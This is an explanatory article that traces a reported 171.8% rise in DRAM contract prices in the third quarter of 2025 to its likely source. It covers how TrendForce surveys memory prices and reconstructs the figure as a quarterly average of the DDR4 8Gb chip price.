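# The 171.8% rise in DRAM contract prices attributed to TrendForce

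## The figure and the market it describes

In early November 2025, the technology news site TechSpot reported that contract prices for DRAM, the working memory in computers, phones and servers, rose 171.8% in the third quarter of 2025 compared with the same quarter of 2024. The site credited the figure to TrendForce, a Taipei market research firm that surveys memory prices and sells the data. TechSpot attributed the rise to growing demand for AI servers and added that DRAM prices had risen more than the price of gold.

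TechSpot was probably not the first to print the number in English. Tom's Hardware's *DRAM prices skyrocket 171% year-over-year, outpacing the rate of gold price increases* has the same 171.8% "as of Q3 2025", but credits the Taiwanese business newspaper Commercial Times (CTEE) rather than TrendForce. Slashdot's summary of that story, *DRAM Costs Surge Past Gold as AI Demand Strains Supply*, went up on 5 November 2025, so Tom's Hardware had published by then. Fudzilla's *DRAM surges past price of gold baas* followed on 6 November, also crediting CTEE.

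The best available estimate is that TechSpot published its own story in the first half of November 2025, most likely around the 7th or 8th. The site numbers its news items in order. Item 108331 ran on 16 June 2025, according to RSS Parrot, an automated service that relays the site's feed, and the DRAM story is item 110173. TechSpot was publishing about a dozen items a day, so it would have reached that number in early November. *Computer memory DRAM prices surge faster than gold* (Ngo, 2026) cited TechSpot on the Vietnamese news site VnExpress on 8 January 2026, so the story had appeared by then, and any reference that dates it to August 2026 is wrong.

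Whatever date is attached to it, the 171.8% figure compares DRAM contract prices in July to September 2025 with those in the same months of 2024. Much of the price rise came later. In the first three months of 2026 alone, contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by 93 to 98%, according to the TrendForce data in Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026). The 369% annual rise in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (November 2026) is easy to confuse with the 171.8%, but it measures the DRAM industry's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, as estimated by another research firm, Counterpoint.

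### DRAM and its families

The 171.8% figure covers only DRAM, or dynamic random-access memory. A DRAM chip stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, with a transistor as the switch. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to rewrite its contents many times a second, which is why it is called "dynamic", and it loses everything when the power goes off. Files that have to survive a restart are stored on other hardware, often a solid-state drive, which uses a different kind of chip called NAND flash. News stories about memory prices tend to cover both DRAM and NAND, because the biggest DRAM makers also make NAND and prices for both were rising in late 2025.

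Most PCs and servers use a standard type of DRAM called DDR ("double data rate"). DDR4 is the older generation and DDR5 the current one. Their modules don't fit the same slots, so somebody who runs DDR4 machines can't switch to DDR5 when DDR4 gets expensive without replacing much of the machine. In 2025 the makers were moving production from DDR4 to DDR5, and TechSpot noted that DDR4 prices had risen faster as a result. Retail prices of DDR4 began rising between July and September, and DDR5 followed in October. In the quarter that the 171.8% covers, the rise in retail prices was therefore mostly in DDR4.

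High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also DRAM. Its makers stack several layers of memory and place the stack beside an AI processor, which lets the processor read and write far more data per second than it could with an ordinary memory module. TrendForce calls all DRAM except HBM "conventional DRAM", and it reports price changes with and without HBM because the two move differently. For the fourth quarter of 2025, for instance, TrendForce (2025) forecast that contract prices would rise 45–50% for conventional DRAM and 50–55% with HBM included.

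DRAMeXchange's *Price Information Center*, the price page of the TrendForce division that tracks memory, has separate contract price entries for standard DRAM, server modules, mobile DRAM and "specialty" DRAM. Each standard DRAM price is for a particular chip of a particular size. Chip makers measure capacity in gigabits, while computer buyers use gigabytes. A byte is eight bits, so an "8Gb" chip holds one gigabyte and a 16-gigabyte PC module needs sixteen of them. The label "1Gx8", which appears next to many quoted prices, means that the chip has roughly a billion addresses with eight bits at each, or 8 gigabits in all.

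A sentence that begins "DRAM prices rose by" could refer to one chip, all memory for PCs, conventional DRAM, or all DRAM including HBM.

### Who makes it and who buys it

Three companies make nearly all DRAM. Evertiq's *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025), which again draws on TrendForce, put the industry's revenue at $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. South Korea's SK hynix took $13.75 billion, or 33.2%, and Samsung, also South Korean, took $13.5 billion, or 32.6%. The American company Micron took $10.65 billion, or about 26%. Other firms, chiefly Taiwanese and Chinese, took the remaining $3.5 billion or so, about 8%. These revenues include HBM. With so few sellers, one company can move the prices of two kinds of memory by shifting production from one to the other.

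The largest buyers are cloud providers, which run big data centres. TechSpot, which counts OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft in this group, said they had become the main customers for memory and storage since the AI boom began. In August 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and NAND flash together would account for 47% of the large cloud providers' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Part of that share reflects higher prices, so it does not measure how many chips they buy. In *The Boom of AI is Behind the Surge in RAM Prices*, an explainer for lay readers, Contreras cited Matteo Rinaldi, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Northeastern University, in reporting that AI companies take most of what the factories produce, leaving less for consumers.

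PC and phone makers also buy directly from the three producers. Module makers such as Adata of Taiwan buy chips, mount them on circuit boards and sell the finished memory sticks. Adata's chairman, Chen Libai, made the prediction of a DRAM "bull market" that several news stories reported alongside the 171.8%. People who build PCs at home are at the end of this chain and pay retail prices, which are different again. Tom's Hardware reported that a Corsair kit of two 16-gigabyte DDR5 modules cost $91 in July 2025 and $183 in early November, and warned that increases in contract prices take time to reach the shops.

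### Contract prices and spot prices

The price in TechSpot's claim is a contract price, which a memory maker and a large buyer agree on for a month or a quarter. Korean reports call it the fixed transaction price. Each pair of companies negotiates separately, and they don't all reach a deal at the same time or on the same terms.

In autumn 2025, for example, TrendForce's forecast for fourth-quarter contract prices could be any of three figures, depending on the date. In late October, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the forecast for all conventional DRAM from 8–13% to 18–23%, as cloud providers increased their orders and final prices remained open. Two days later, a month into the quarter, its *DRAM Contract Price Oct. 2025* (2025) reported that some PC makers had already closed deals at increases of 20–25%, and forecast 25–30% for the quarter as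 a whole. SK hynix had settled quickly, while Samsung wanted a larger increase and Micron was drawing out its negotiations. Four weeks later, TrendForce's forecast for the same quarter was the 45–50% mentioned above.

The deals are confidential. Outsiders get only a high, a low and an average price for each product, which DRAMeXchange compiles by asking buyers and makers.

Spot prices come from a different market, where chips are traded for immediate delivery. DRAMeXchange updates these prices three times a day, mainly from actual transactions. The traders include memory makers, computer makers, distributors, module makers and brokers. The spot market is much smaller than the contract market, which TrendForce's *Spot and Contract Prices Split Ways* (2019) put at over 90% of all DRAM. That share could well have shifted since, so it is only a rough guide.

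Because the spot market is small and fast-moving, its prices can diverge from contract prices for a while. In July 2019, Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three materials used in making electronics. Spot prices rose by 24% on average that month in response to the news. Contract prices fell because makers had three to five months of unsold stock and demand for PCs and phones was weak. The contract price of a mainstream 8-gigabyte DDR4 product dropped 10.5%, from $28.50 to $25.50. TrendForce thought at the time that the spot increase mostly reflected nervousness, with very little actual trading behind it.

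In late 2025 contract and spot prices were both rising, but spot trading was again thin. TrendForce recorded a 7.1% rise in the average spot price of the DDR4 1Gx8 chip in one week in November, from $11.071 to $11.857, while sellers held back stock and little changed hands. By March 2026, spot prices were above contract prices and buyers were waiting for the outcome of the next round of contract talks, according to TrendForce's *Memory Spot Price Update* (2026). In July, contract prices were rising more slowly while DDR5 spot prices kept climbing, Han reported in *DDR5 module spot prices hit record highs* (2026).

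A few lines after the 171.8% rise in contract prices, TechSpot's article gives the day's highest spot prices for two 16-gigabit chips. In a little over a week, these had risen from $28 to $37 for DDR4 (32%) and from $20 to $33 for DDR5 (65%). The spot prices are recent and startling (the older chip cost more than the newer one), but they don't confirm a change in contract prices over the year that ended in September.

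### Reading a rise of 171.8%

A year-on-year change compares a price with the same period a year earlier. A quarter-on-quarter change compares it with the quarter just before. TrendForce's forecasts are mostly of the quarterly kind, the 171.8% is of the yearly kind, and the two can look wildly different for the same product. Here is an invented chip that costs $10 at the start:

| Quarter | Price | Change on the quarter before | Change on the year before |
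|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter, year 1 | $10.00 | | |
| Fourth quarter, year 1 | $9.00 | −10% | |
| First quarter, year 2 | $9.00 | 0% | |
| Second quarter, year 2 | $13.50 | +50% | |
| Third quarter, year 2 | $27.18 | +101% | +171.8% |

A rise of 171.8% means that the buyer pays 2.718 times the old price. A common mistake is to read it as 1.718 times the old price, which would give $17.18 here. The quarterly changes multiply, so the yearly change is 0.9 × 1 × 1.5 × 2.013, or 2.718. Nearly all of the increase in this example came in the last six months, but the yearly figure doesn't show this. A steady climb of about 28% in each of the four quarters would have produced the same yearly rise.

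The percentage depends on the starting price as well as the final one. If the invented chip had cost $20 a year earlier instead of $10, the same $27.18 would be a rise of 36%. A very large yearly rise can mean that prices have become very high, that they were unusually low a year earlier, or both.

The 171.8% looks odd next to what TrendForce was publishing about the same quarter. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Aug. 2025* (2025) reports that PC DRAM contract prices rose 8–13% in the third quarter of 2025 from the quarter before. Even with a 13% rise, prices could finish the third quarter 171.8% up on the year only if they were already about 2.4 times their third-quarter 2024 level in the second quarter. Either PC DRAM prices had more than doubled by then, or the 171.8% refers to something narrower than PC memory.

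The same TrendForce summary gives a reason to suspect that the narrower reading is correct. DDR5 prices rose only moderately that quarter, while prices for DDR4, which was in acutely short supply, rose substantially, so the price of a single DDR4 chip could have risen far more than the average. The period is also ambiguous, because "as of Q3", in the Tom's Hardware wording, could refer to the average of three months or only to the last of them, and the difference matters when prices are moving this fast. It is therefore unclear which price rose by 171.8% and whether it represents DRAM as a whole.

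## How TrendForce surveys contract prices

TrendForce publishes several sets of contract prices, covering different types of memory and different buyers. The 171.8% figure could have come directly from one of them, or a journalist could have calculated it from two prices a year apart.

### From quote to settled price

The memory maker quotes a price for the coming month or quarter, the buyer bargains over price and quantity, and the chips ship on the agreed terms until the next round. The talks often run into the period they cover. Most makers and PC companies agreed on DDR4 prices for the second quarter of 2025 in late April, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price May 2025* (2025). On 30 July, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025), a weekly publication for paying members, reported that third-quarter prices were still open. A day later, TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Jul.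 2025* (2025) reported that some companies had finished negotiating and others had talks planned for August.

Negotiations for the fourth quarter of 2025 took longer, and the quotes kept changing. On 22 October Micron was pushing for a much larger rise in PC memory prices than SK hynix had proposed, TrendForce reported. By 19 November one supplier had stopped quoting and expected to return with higher prices, according to that week's TrendForce bulletin. After aggressive quotes from Samsung, TrendForce raised its estimate of the quarter's increase in server memory prices to 43–48%, according to the listing at GII Research, which resells TrendForce reports. At the end of November the big makers were closing deals fast and raising prices quickly, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Nov. 2025* (2025). A PC maker that signed in October probably paid less than one that signed in late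 November for the same quarter's memory.

Some contracts run longer. Buyers once locked in prices for six to twelve months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung and SK hynix shorten memory contracts*. Quarterly talks usually moved those prices by no more than about 10% either way, according to the Korean newspaper ETNews, as cited in TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Reportedly Shift to Short-Term, Post-Settlement Deals* (2026).

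Terms tend to shorten when prices move quickly. In November 2018, as prices fell, some companies switched from quarterly to monthly deals and a few contract prices fell twice in one month, which TrendForce's *Prices for Some Contracts Adjusted Downward Twice in 4Q18* (2018) calls very rare. In early 2026 prices were rising, and this time the sellers wanted short terms. ETNews reported that some makers had also added "post-settlement" clauses to deals with large American technology companies. Under such a clause, a buyer who contracts for DRAM at 100 won owes another 100 won if the market price has doubled by the end of the contract. Meanwhile, Taiwanese makers such as Nanya and Winbond were signing long deals that fixed the volume and left the price flexible, according to the Commercial Times report in TrendForce's *Volume-Locked, Price-Flexible LTAs Gain Ground in DRAM* (2026).

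If a price can change after delivery, neither buyer nor seller can give a surveyor the final price at the time. These reports date from January and February 2026, so the new clauses probably had little effect on the 171.8% figure, but they complicate price comparisons for 2026.

### Who answers, and what DRAMeXchange does with the answers

DRAMeXchange's *FAQ* defines a contract price as one that buyer and seller have already settled for a specific quantity. For DRAM, the buyers are PC makers and the sellers are DRAM manufacturers. Server modules and mobile memory have their own surveys, so the main monthly "DRAM contract price" is a price for PC memory. The cloud providers that news stories blamed for the rise are not among these buyers, but they can still affect the price, because manufacturers that shift production to server memory have less to sell to PC makers.

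DRAMeXchange also excludes special deals between sellers and a small group of strategic customers. This keeps unusual prices out of the average but may also leave out some very large orders.

DRAMeXchange collects contract prices mainly by asking PC makers about their DRAM purchases and memory makers about their sales. The FAQ describes a "direct or indirect survey" that also includes distributors and agents. DRAMeXchange then combines the answers with the companies' views on where prices are going and its own market checks to produce a price range. The result, which it calls an "estimate and assessment", involves judgment as well as arithmetic.

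The wider research described in DRAMeXchange's *Market Intelligence* includes detailed surveys of the makers' output and interviews with computer companies, traders and distributors. DRAMeXchange does not say how many companies it asks about prices, what share of them reply or how it weights each reply, so an outsider can't tell whether an order for ten million chips counts for more than an order for ten thousand. In *DRAMeXchange Market Intelligence Membership Services* (2021), TrendForce does not guarantee that its data is accurate or complete, though that is a standard disclaimer for a company that sells research.

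DRAMeXchange defines its published average only as "the average of all prices", and calculates the percentage change from the average in the previous issue. A 16-gigabyte DDR4 laptop module shows how far apart the high and low prices can be. The April 2025 prices come from TrendForce's free table (TrendForce, 2025), and those for the other two months come from later versions of it (TrendForce, 2026; TrendForce, 2026).

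| End of month | High | Low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $34.50 | $32.50 | $33.50 |
| December 2025 | $113.50 | $49.00 | $87.00 |
| September 2026 | $295.00 | $255.00 | $275.00 |

In April 2025 all buyers paid about the same, but by December one was paying more than twice as much as another for the same kind of module. The lowest price had not changed since the previous issue, although the average had risen by 18.4%, so at least one buyer was probably still paying an older price. The December average is $5.75 above the midpoint between the highest and lowest prices, so DRAMeXchange must be using more than those two prices, but whether it takes a simple mean or gives more weight to larger orders is unknown.

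### Dollar prices and percentage ranges

News stories quote three different TrendForce products as "DRAM contract prices":

| What it covers | Form | Example | Free version | Paid version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named chip or module | Dollar price, monthly | DDR4 16GB laptop module, $87.00 in December 2025 | Table with a selection of products, some weeks late | Early notice, past prices, more products |
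| A segment: PC, server, mobile, graphics or consumer | Percentage range for the quarter | Server DRAM, up 43–48% in the fourth quarter of 2025 | Some ranges and comments in press releases | Segment reports and forecasts |
| All DRAM | Percentage range for the quarter, with and without HBM | Up 45–50% without HBM and 50–55% with it, same quarter | Press releases | Longer forecasts and data files |

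The three can differ widely for the same months. In July 2025, for instance, TrendForce's *Transition between DRAM Generations Drives Diverging 3Q25 Price Trends* (2025) forecast rises of 10–15% for conventional DRAM and more than 40% for consumer DDR4.

The decimal in 171.8% suggests that the figure probably came from the price of a named chip or module, not a broader measure. TrendForce's public ranges are quarterly and in whole percentages, so combining four of them gives only a rough yearly change. Four quarterly rises of 25–30%, for example, compound to anything between 144% and 186%. Two dollar prices a year apart give a percentage change that can be calculated to any number of decimals. A broader measure is still possible, because paying clients may get finer figures than the public does.

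HBM prices move less than those of other DRAM, as TrendForce noted in *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026), so including HBM in the average should make a steep rise look smaller. Yet TrendForce's range for the fourth quarter of 2025 was five points higher with HBM than without it.

A change in the product mix is one possible explanation. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3e, then the current generation of HBM, cost more than four times as much as DDR5, according to TrendForce. Suppose a maker ships 90 units of ordinary memory at $1 and 10 units of HBM at $4. The average price is $1.30. If it ships 88 and 12 the next quarter, the average is $1.36, almost 5% higher, even though neither price changed. TrendForce does not explain in its press releases how it blends the two. In its forecast for the first quarter of 2026, the order was reversed, with a rise of 90–95% for conventional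 DRAM and 80–85% with HBM included.

### What is free, and when it appears

TrendForce sells most of the detail. In 2021, a Silver membership of DRAMeXchange cost $2,000 and a Gold membership $6,000. Gold members got new contract prices at the end of each month, before the website was updated. Server and mobile contract prices came in separate packages, at $15,000 and $8,000. More expensive memberships add monthly or quarterly price forecasts, according to DRAMeXchange's *Membership*. By 2025, the membership offered with TrendForce's two-page *DRAM Contract Price Sep. 2025* (2025) cost $8,800, and the one offered with its ten-page *4Q25 Memory Price Forecast* (2025) cost $23,000.

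Silver, the cheapest TrendForce membership, lets members download five years of monthly contract prices, according to the service list in TrendForce's *Semiconductor*. A newspaper with this membership could therefore calculate a yearly rise itself and credit TrendForce for the data, even if TrendForce never published the percentage.

Everyone else has the free table, which runs weeks late. On 14 May 2025 it still showed prices from 31 March (TrendForce, 2025). On 3 November 2026 it showed prices from 30 September, and on 18 November it still did (TrendForce, 2026). If the delay was similar in early November 2025, when the 171.8% figure appeared in the press, anyone who checked the free table then would have found prices from the end of September, which would naturally be described as "as of Q3".

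### The calendar of price changes

Because many DRAM contracts run for a quarter, prices tend to jump in January, April, July and October and then hold steady until the next quarter. Jeong reported in *D-RAM and NAND Flash August Fixed Transaction Prices 'Stable'* that the price of a common PC chip rose 5% in January 2021, 26.67% in April and 7.89% in July, and did not change in the months between. In a year like that, the price at the end of July is also the price at the end of September, so a "third-quarter price" is the same whether it means the average of the three months or the price in the last one.

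The pattern doesn't always hold. The price of the same type of chip, the DDR4 8Gb, rose every month from April to July 2025, according to Asia Economy's *DRAM Fixed Transaction Price Surges for Fourth Consecutive Month in July*. In autumn 2024 it had dropped in September and again in November, neither of which begins a quarter. The September drop complicates interpretation of the 171.8% because it left the price at the end of the third quarter of 2024 below that quarter's average. A comparison of September with September therefore gives a larger rise than one that uses the quarter's average as its base.

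According to DRAMeXchange's FAQ, most companies set contract prices for two weeks to a month, which doesn't quite fit a quarterly calendar either. The FAQ is undated, and its list of contract products was last updated in July 2022, so it may describe a different phase of the market. Companies have switched between monthly and quarterly deals before, as in 2018.

### How the forecast for late 2025 moved

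TrendForce forecasts its quarterly ranges before the quarter starts and revises them as deals come in. For conventional DRAM in the fourth quarter of 2025, it published these:

| Date | Conventional DRAM | Including HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2025 | 8–13% | 13–18% |
| 29 October 2025 | 18–23% | not given |
| 26 November 2025 | 45–50% | 50–55% |
| 26 February 2026, as the result | 45–50% | 50–55% |

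In September, TrendForce's *DRAM Prices to Continue Rising in 4Q25* (2025) forecast strong demand for servers but only a slight rise in PC memory prices, because PC makers were about to cut their purchases. When TrendForce raised the range five weeks later, it warned that it would probably have to raise it again. (Its 25–30% figure from 31 October covers only PC DRAM, so it does not belong in this series.) When TrendForce raised the range again in late November, it reported that DRAM makers had almost run out of stock. Cloud providers were willing to pay more, and other buyers had to match them to get any memory.

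A company that budgeted from the upper end of the September forecast would have set aside $113 for memory that had cost $100 in the third quarter. At the final range, it needed $145 to $150. Prices again rose more than forecast in the following quarter. TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) raised the forecast for conventional DRAM from 55–60% to 90–95%, and the actual increase was 93–98%.

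All these ranges are five points wide, as is TrendForce's forecast of 10–15% for the fourth quarter of 2026, reported in Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). A forecaster would normally give a wider range when less certain, but TrendForce's range was no wider in September than in November. The width therefore looks like a convention and is no guide to the likely error. The outcome was at least 32 points above the top of the first range.

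The 171.8% figure appeared after the third quarter had ended, so none of this counts directly against it. But it does mean a TrendForce percentage needs a date and a note on whether it is a forecast or a result.

### Why contract prices, and how far to trust them

TrendForce tells readers to watch contract prices, and in November 2025 it repeated that the spot market is "not the best indicator" of current price trends. Since the start of September, the spot price of one common DDR4 chip had risen 158% and that of a DDR5 chip 307%, while buyers struggled to keep up and trading volume shrank. According to DRAMeXchange, only 5–10% of DRAM makers' output is sold on the spot market, which is consistent with TrendForce's 2019 figure of over 90% for contract sales.

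This is a good reason to prefer contract prices as a measure of what most buyers pay, but it doesn't make the contract survey more accurate. Spot prices for common chips come mainly from actual trades, whereas contract prices come from what companies tell DRAMeXchange, and outsiders can't inspect the contracts. Those companies also have a stake in the resulting average. DRAMeXchange counts the top DRAM makers among its members, so some of the firms that supply the prices can read the average before their next negotiation. There is no evidence that any of them has slanted its answers, but an outsider would have no way to tell.

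Three companies make nearly all DRAM, so the average contract price at the end of a month depends heavily on which of them have settled by then. If SK hynix has signed and Samsung is holding out for a higher price, the published price may be lower than the average for the whole quarter.

The makers' revenue provides a partial check on TrendForce's contract prices, but the two don't match well. TrendForce reported that contract prices, including HBM, rose 50–55% in the fourth quarter of 2025. In the same release, it estimated that average selling prices (revenue divided by the amount of memory shipped) rose about 40% at Samsung, 25% at SK hynix and 17% at Micron. TrendForce attributes Micron's low figure to earlier negotiations and SK hynix's to its larger share of HBM. But the 50–55% already includes HBM, and even Samsung's increase was well below that. Most likely, the contract range reflects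 the latest round of deals, while some of the memory shipped that quarter was sold at prices set in earlier rounds. The special deals that DRAMeXchange excludes may also explain some of the gap. Whatever the cause, contract prices can rise much more than the average price customers pay.

A figure credited to TrendForce may not come from its analysts. The company also runs a news service, TrendForce News, which by its own description operates independently of the research team and often passes on other outlets' reports. On 19 September 2025 it published *DDR4, DDR5 October Prices to See Double-Digit Gains*, in which the forecasts come from industry sources cited in the Commercial Times. The 171.8% figure has been credited to both that newspaper and TrendForce. Both credits could be right if the Commercial Times took its prices from TrendForce's monthly survey and calculated the increase itself.

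## The monthly price of one older chip as the likely source of the figure

A rise of 171.8% is hard to reconcile with what TrendForce published about PC memory as a whole, but it roughly matches the rise in the price of one chip, the DDR4 8Gb. Korean newspapers report this chip's average contract price at the end of each month from DRAMeXchange's survey. The Asia Business Daily calls it a general-purpose chip found in various devices and an indicator of where DRAM prices are going. A journalist who wanted a single number for "DRAM contract prices" could easily have chosen this one.

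The simplest test is to average the chip's price over July, August and September 2025 and compare it with the average for the same months of 2024. If the 2025 average is 171.8% higher, the chip is probably the source. Four of the six monthly prices are well documented. The prices for July 2024 and August 2025 are estimates, though other reports narrow both to a fairly small range.

### The six prices

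Asia Economy reported that the chip cost $3.90 in July 2025, up 50% from June. Dividing $3.90 by 1.5 gives a June price of $2.60. The newspaper also reported the changes for the preceding months, and the same method gives $2.10 for May, $1.65 for April and $1.35 for March.

The price was flat before that. Asia Economy says it was stable for four months "until December 2024", but that can't be right, because the same article reports a 20.59% fall in November. SemiMedia's *PC DRAM contract price surges 50% in July amid tight supply* (2025) gives the same percentages and places the four stable months after the falls, which would be December to March. The price was therefore $1.70 in October and $1.35 from November through March.

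The Asia Business Daily's *DRAM Drops 17% in September... NAND Flash Also Falls by Double Digits* gives a September 2024 price of $1.70, down 17.07% from the previous month, which implies an August price of $2.05. Working back from July 2025 through the monthly changes also gives $1.70 for September, provided the price didn't change in October 2024. All these reports take their numbers from DRAMeXchange, so their agreement is evidence that the newspapers copied the numbers correctly, but not that the survey itself is accurate.

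*Soaring Prices for Legacy DRAM* (Jang, 2025) gives a contract price of $6.30 for September 2025 and $7.00 for October. Spot prices offer a rough check. The Asia Business Daily reported that the average spot price of a DDR4 8Gb chip was $5.868 on 22 September, which is about 7% below that month's contract price.

The August 2025 price has to be inferred from two reports. Jang reported that October's rise was the seventh in a row of at least 10%, the longest such run since DRAMeXchange began tracking the price. September's price was therefore at least 10% above August's, so August's was at most $5.73. The headline of Edaily's *D램 가격 또 최고치…8월 25달러로 작년 동기 대비 4.4배* (2026) puts the August 2026 DRAM price at $25, 4.4 times the price a year before. Dividing $25 by 4.4 gives $5.68, but because 4.4 is rounded, anything from $5.62 to $5.75 would fit. An August 2025 price of $5.70 is consistent with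 both reports.

The Edaily headline doesn't name the chip, and the story's summary refers only to "general-purpose DRAM". Korean month-end reports normally use that label for the DDR4 8Gb, so it is reasonable to assume Edaily meant that chip. If it meant another, the lower limit for August 2025 drops to $4.29 (10% above July).

The July 2024 price is the least certain of the six. Around mid-July, the average spot price of the mainstream DDR4 chip was $1.995, and TrendForce noted that spot prices were below contract prices, so the contract price was probably at least $2.00. It was probably also below $2.28, because a higher price would have meant a double-digit fall in August, and Asia Economy lists only September and November as months with falls of that size.

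The Asia Business Daily described prices as relatively stable from May 2024 until the September drop, which suggests that July's price was close to August's $2.05. Samsung and SK hynix had finished negotiating their third-quarter PC memory prices by late July, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Aug. 2024* (2024), so the July and August averages probably reflect much the same deals. The July estimate used here is $2.10, which would make August's fall 2.4%.

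| Month | Average contract price, DDR4 8Gb | Change on the month before | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | $2.10 | | Estimate |
| August 2024 | $2.05 | −2.4% | Price derived, change estimated |
| September 2024 | $1.70 | −17.07% | Reported |
| October 2024 | $1.70 | 0% | Derived |
| November 2024 | $1.35 | −20.59% | Derived from reported changes |
| December 2024 to March 2025 | $1.35 | 0% | Derived from reported changes |
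| April 2025 | $1.65 | +22.22% | Derived from reported changes |
| May 2025 | $2.10 | +27.27% | Derived from reported changes |
| June 2025 | $2.60 | +23.81% | Derived from reported changes |
| July 2025 | $3.90 | +50% | Reported |
| August 2025 | $5.70 | +46.2% | Estimate |
| September 2025 | $6.30 | +10.5% | Price reported, change estimated |
| October 2025 | $7.00 | +11.1% | Reported |

### The calculation

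The three prices for 2025 add up to $15.90 and the three for 2024 to $5.85:

(3.90 + 5.70 + 6.30) ÷ (2.10 + 2.05 + 1.70) = 15.90 ÷ 5.85 = 2.718

That is a rise of 171.8%, the same as the published figure to the decimal. The average price went from $1.95 to $5.30.

This is a reconstruction, and no known article sets out the sum. Its weight depends on the two estimates. Every price in the table that comes from a report is a multiple of five cents. If the two missing prices are as well, August 2025 was either $5.65 or $5.70, and July 2024 was somewhere between $2.00 and $2.25. The yearly rise for each combination would be:

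| July 2024 price | If August 2025 was $5.65 | If August 2025 was $5.70 |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 175.7% | 176.5% |
| $2.05 | 173.3% | 174.1% |
| $2.10 | 170.9% | 171.8% |
| $2.15 | 168.6% | 169.5% |
| $2.20 | 166.4% | 167.2% |
| $2.25 | 164.2% | 165.0% |

Only one of the twelve combinations, $2.10 and $5.70, gives 171.8%. It would be circular to choose those prices because they produce the published figure and then treat the match as confirmation. Without that choice, the reports support a rise of between about 162% and 177%, and the published figure is well within that range. (If Edaily's headline is about another chip, the range starts at about 140%.) Month-end reports giving $2.10 for July 2024 and $5.70 for August 2025 would make the match very hard to attribute to chance. If either price were five cents different, the figure would have to come from another product or another calculation.

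Even with that gap, the DDR4 8Gb is easily the best candidate. Its price rose by about the right amount over the right period, and the press already used the chip as shorthand for DRAM. The contract price of a DDR4 memory module is difficult to rule out, though. A module is mostly a set of DDR4 chips on a board, so its price could have risen by a similar percentage.

### How the choice of months changes the answer

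The year-over-year change depends heavily on the month chosen, because the price rose in every month of the third quarter of 2025 and had fallen sharply at the end of the same quarter in 2024.

| Period | 2024 price | 2025 price | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | $2.10 | $3.90 | 85.7% |
| August | $2.05 | $5.70 | 178.0% |
| September | $1.70 | $6.30 | 270.6% |
| Average of the three months | $1.95 | $5.30 | 171.8% |

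The same chip could therefore have been reported as "up 86%" or "up 271%" in the same quarter. Averaging the three percentages instead of the prices gives yet another figure, 178.1%.

No single month's price rise matches the published 171.8%. For July to match, the chip must have cost about $1.43 in July 2024, far below even the spot price at the time. September's two reported prices give a rise of 271%. August comes closest, but it would need a 2025 price of $5.57, which would make the $25 in Edaily's headline 4.5 times the earlier price, not 4.4. If the figure is about this chip, it must be an average for the quarter.

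A simple average weights each month equally, whatever the quantity sold, but buyers may not have spread their orders evenly. In July 2025 TrendForce noted that some DDR4 supply had been contracted early, in June, and that DDR4 was selling at higher prices in lower volumes. If buyers got half of the quarter's chips at July's price and a quarter each at August's and September's, they would have paid $4.95 on average, 154% more than the $1.95 of a year earlier. The real split is unknown, but anyone who bought early paid a good deal less than the published average.

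The monthly series also resolves the contradiction with the 8–13% rise that TrendForce reported for PC memory in the third quarter of 2025. The DDR4 8Gb chip averaged $2.12 in the second quarter of 2025, 9% more than in the third quarter of 2024. Its average price then rose 150% in the third quarter, to $5.30. About 95% of the year-over-year increase in dollars came in that quarter.

So the DDR4 chip that newspapers treat as an indicator of DRAM prices was a poor guide to PC memory prices that summer. By October it was misleading in the other direction, rising only 11.1% that month while a DDR5 laptop module rose 25.5%, to $59, according to Jang.

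### What the Commercial Times reported

The Commercial Times article, which is in Chinese, is the one document that might settle the question, but it is known only through English-language retellings. Tom's Hardware reports that contract prices were up 171.8% "as of Q3 2025". TweakTown's *DDR5 memory costs double as DRAM prices surge by 171.8%*, which also credits the Commercial Times, places the rise "in Q3 2025". Neither article names a chip, and neither does Ngo, who credits TrendForce and writes about the third quarter as a whole.

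The wording with "in" fits the reconstruction better than the other one because it suggests a quarterly average rather than the price at the end of September.

Tom's Hardware's explanation of the 171.8% figure doesn't work. The site concludes that the figure is the result of rises that "compounded", including a 15–20% rise in DRAM and NAND contract prices that it covered in September and increases of up to 50% for the fourth quarter. But the fourth quarter began after the period that the figure covers, so those increases can't have contributed to it. Without them, four quarterly rises of 20% in a row would compound to only 107%, and the price of at least the DDR4 8Gb chip was falling in late 2024.

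The free TrendForce summaries don't include the number either. Those for July and August 2025 report quarterly changes and compare DDR4 with DDR5 in words, but give no yearly percentage. TrendForce's paid data is therefore the most likely source.

If this reconstruction is right, the claim should have been that the average contract price of the DDR4 8Gb chip rose 171.8%. The Commercial Times may have left out the name of the chip, or the sites that passed the story on may have dropped it before it reached the English headlines.

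### The low starting price

Part of the rise comes from the chip's low price in 2024. PC makers had plenty of memory in stock that autumn and were buying less, and the price fell 17.07% in September, the largest monthly drop since April 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily. September is part of the base quarter, and if the price had stayed at $2.05 that month, the yearly rise would have been 156% instead of 171.8%.

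The second fall, to $1.35 in November 2024, came too late to affect the figure. It's easy to mistake $1.35 for the starting point of the calculation, because it was the lowest price in the series and the recovery started from there. Measured from that low, the third-quarter average of $5.30 is a rise of 293%, not 171.8%.

Prices were already low before either fall. The same chip cost $4.10 in August 2021, as Jeong reported at the time, more than twice the base of $1.95. The average for the third quarter of 2025, $5.30, was 29% above that 2021 price. It was still expensive for an ageing chip that its makers were phasing out, and the price kept climbing. It reached $7.00 in October, the highest since December 2018, according to Jang.

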